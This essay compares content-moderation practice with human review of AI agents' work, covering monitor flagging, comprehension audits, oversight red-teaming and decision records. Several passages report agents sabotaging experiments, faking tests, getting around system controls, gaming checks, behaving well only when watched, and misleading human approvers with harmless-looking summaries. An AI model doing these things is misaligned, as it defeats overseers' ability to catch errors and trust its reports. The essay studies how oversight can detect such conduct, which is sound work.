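Reading so few transcripts can still be useful, but only if software picks the right ones. Suppose an agent sabotages an experiment in 100 of 100 million transcripts. If people read 50 transcripts at random, they have a 0.005% chance of seeing any of the 100. If the monitors flag all 100, and people read 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts at random, the chance rises to 5%. People can find the sabotage reliably only if another layer of software ranks the 100 near the top of the flagged transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that AI agents often do a first review before people see a case,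 so this ranking may exist, but its recall is not public.

### How does AI work differ from a post?

The measurements so far support the prediction that people will check a smaller share of AI work. Whether moderation is also a guide to the consequences of checking less depends on whether a reviewer can judge each item separately, whether people complain about mistakes and can undo them, whether an objective test exists, and whether the work is designed to get past the check.

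A moderator can usually judge a short post by itself, and a mistake affects that post. In code and research, later steps build on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil the work that follows. Suppose a project has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and any flaw spoils the result. About 40% of such projects fail (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If people check a random tenth of the steps and fix every flaw they find, the failure rate drops only to about 36%.

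Errors can spread in moderation too. A reviewer wrongly added one cartoon to a matching bank, which led Meta to remove posts by more than 200 people. And in software, separate components and tests stop many flaws from spreading. The difference is one of degree, but it makes a low average error rate per item less reassuring for AI work than for moderation.

Bodkin and colleagues therefore want to examine whole contributions, which may span many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. In their proposed comprehension audits, independent auditors would ask the people responsible to explain the work without help from AI. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work. If the staff behind a quarter of all contributions couldn't explain them, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the failure rate were 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the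 same chance. No frontier company has tried these audits yet.

AI companies can rely on complaints to reveal mistakes even less than platforms can, at least in research. People whose posts are removed have a reason to complain, and customers and colleagues often report bugs in code. But nobody may report a flawed experiment if everyone who could notice the flaw relies on the result instead of checking it. The closest equivalent in moderation is a harmful post that nobody reports. Of the remedies that EFF recommends for moderation, regular audits would work for AI research, but appeals to a human moderator would not, because they depend on someone complaining.

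Most removals and most code changes are easy to undo, but a flaw in a trained model is not. Bodkin and colleagues point out that fixing one requires expensive retraining and the company may never detect it. Moderation isn't fully reversible either. A news video restored after a month has lost most of its audience, and removing a harmful post doesn't change what people have already seen. In both fields, it makes sense to act first and check later only when a decision is easy to reverse. An AI company would lose little by checking a change to an internal web page afterwards, but it would lose a great deal by doing the same with the data for a major training run.

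AI work has its clearest advantage over content moderation in testing. Reasonable people disagree about whether a joke is hateful, but a program passes a test or fails it, and software can check a formal proof. An AI company could therefore know more about its unread code than a platform knows about its unread posts. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and they can't determine whether an experiment was worth running or whether its results support the conclusion. If the same agent wrote the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding, much as a model that labels a sample can share the mistakes of the model it is grading.

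The last and most serious difference is that an agent trained to complete tasks may learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the work, while a classifier scores posts without trying to win a reviewer's agreement. Bodkin and colleagues cite research on agents that left work incomplete, faked tests or got around system controls.

Moderation also has opponents, such as spammers and people who use coded spellings to get past filters, but they are outsiders who mostly learn only whether a post stayed up. An AI agent may be able to read the tests it has to pass, and the monitor checking its work may be a copy of the same model. Human reviewers may also be targets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to wear out the people who approve an agent's actions, or to mislead them with harmless-looking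 summaries.

The history of content moderation is too reassuring about how well spot checks would work on AI agents. A platform can check a random sample of removals and expect its classifier to make similar mistakes on similar posts next week. But an agent that can recognise a check may behave well only when it expects one.

### Which lessons carry over?

The number of human judgements is worth tracking in both fields, because reviewers need practice to stay good at reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that "oversight degrades the overseer". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can check. Reviewers then begin to approve requests by reflex, possibly long before anything visibly fails. The evidence for lost skill is strongest among learners. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised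 experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs than those who did not.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. Counting only approvals would therefore overstate the loss of oversight, because some of it would now take the form of interruptions. But interruptions can't replace all the lost approvals, because a person has to be watching to interrupt.

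Unclear definitions are as much of a problem for AI work. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development as of August 2026, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all this without understanding the work. Similarly, when the DSA database lists a removal as "partially automated", it is unclear whether the person involved understood the decision. The word "reviewed" is also unclear. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 21% of pull requests were reviewed in April 2026 if a review requires a human comment, 68% if a silent approval counts, and at least 84% if AI reviews count too.

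Content moderation is a poor guide to AI work in two respects. Platforms' main safeguard is to act first and let the affected person appeal, which fails when nobody knows they were affected. The speed of the change at TikTok also doesn't predict its speed at AI companies. TikTok's automated share took about five years to rise from 21% to 97%, while the share of pull requests reviewed by AI at the software company rose from a fifth to more than four-fifths in little more than a year.

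### Could less human review work as well?

Some people think human review of AI work isn't worth saving. The software researcher Monperrus argues that human code review worked because people wrote and reviewed code at similar speeds. He says AI has ended that balance, and that its code is harder to review because it looks plausible. He calls mandatory human review a dead end and concludes that AI should both write and review the code.

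Part of this argument is convincing. About half of the pull requests at the software company received only silent approvals, both before and after the change. If many of those were reflexive, an AI reviewer that reads every line might catch more bugs than the person it replaces. AI review should be compared with the hurried human review that companies actually have.

Moderation tests the optimistic view. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated reviewers working with AI, using platforms' reported staff numbers and the best public models. The simulated reviewers prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets on average across six languages, so human review at current staffing is a low standard to beat. But in every language, full automation either removed large amounts of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate speech.

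The models were much better at selecting tweets for people to review. About half of all hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of content that the models scored highest, so a reviewer who started there would find them about 16 times as often as one who read at random. This supports using fewer, better-targeted human judgements, but not eliminating them. It also assumes that the content doesn't adapt to the ranking, whereas an AI agent might adapt its work to avoid review.

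To show that AI code review is as good as human review, a company could randomly assign low-risk changes to one or the other and count the defects found over the following year. Random assignment matters because developers may otherwise give AI the safer changes. If the defect rate were 1.0% after human review and 1.5% after AI review, the company would need about 7,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reverts alone would be a poor measure of defects. People who don't know how each change was reviewed should also examine a sample for security and maintainability.

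Rare, deliberate failures need a different test, because a random trial would probably include none. Bodkin and colleagues describe oversight red-teaming, a proposal by Chan and others in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether the normal checks catch it. If they catch 95 of 100 attempts, the estimated detection rate is 95%, with a margin of about four points. The result applies only to the kinds of sabotage the testers thought of, but it is much better evidence than a low number of known incidents. Until companies publish results like these, it is reasonable to hypothesize that routine code can be as accurate with less human review, but there is little basis for assuming the same of research that nobody can easily test.

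### Would a public record of each decision suit AI work?

Open-source software already has such a record, which is in several ways better than the DSA Transparency Database. A pull request's history usually contains the change itself, the reviewers' names, their comments and the dates, and anyone can see whether the change was later reverted. The DSA database contains neither the post nor any correction. Bodkin and colleagues could therefore use public data to measure human review at hundreds of organisations. The record is still incomplete, because it doesn't show when someone reads a change without commenting. Developers also don't always disclose their use of AI, so the 17% of pull requests with traceable AI use is a minimum.

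Volume wouldn't prevent AI companies from keeping a similar record. One entry for each of Anthropic's transcripts would mean 50 to 100 million entries a week, and the DSA database received nearly 150 million statements a week in the six months to September 2026. Confidentiality is the bigger obstacle, because publishing every change to a frontier model's code or training data would reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses. A public version would have to leave out the work itself.

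The entries would then resemble statements of reasons, which give little detail. *Record Sufficiency* lists ten questions that a reader needs answered to understand and challenge a decision. The DSA format covers four of them fully, two partly and four not at all. The four it leaves out include how to challenge the decision and whether anyone could reconstruct it from the record. Of the 25 real statements examined in the paper, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

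Better forms wouldn't make the records honest. In the same paper, a deliberately false record passed every automatic check. The paper also cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a log written only by the company under audit can't prove that nothing is missing. An AI company could truthfully state that a person approved every entry in its log while leaving out the runs that no one approved.

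A more workable arrangement would keep the detailed records inside the company and give independent auditors access to them. The auditors could compare claims of human review with data that the reviewers don't write, such as repository histories and computing logs. The public would get totals, with fixed definitions of "reviewed" and "approved". Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Bodkin and colleagues, although neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work.

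The most useful fields, which the DSA database lacks, would show whether a person opened the work before it took effect, what they changed, and whether anyone later found a mistake. Reading time would be easy to fake, since a reviewer can leave a window open. *Record Sufficiency* cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records meant to hold their organisations to account.
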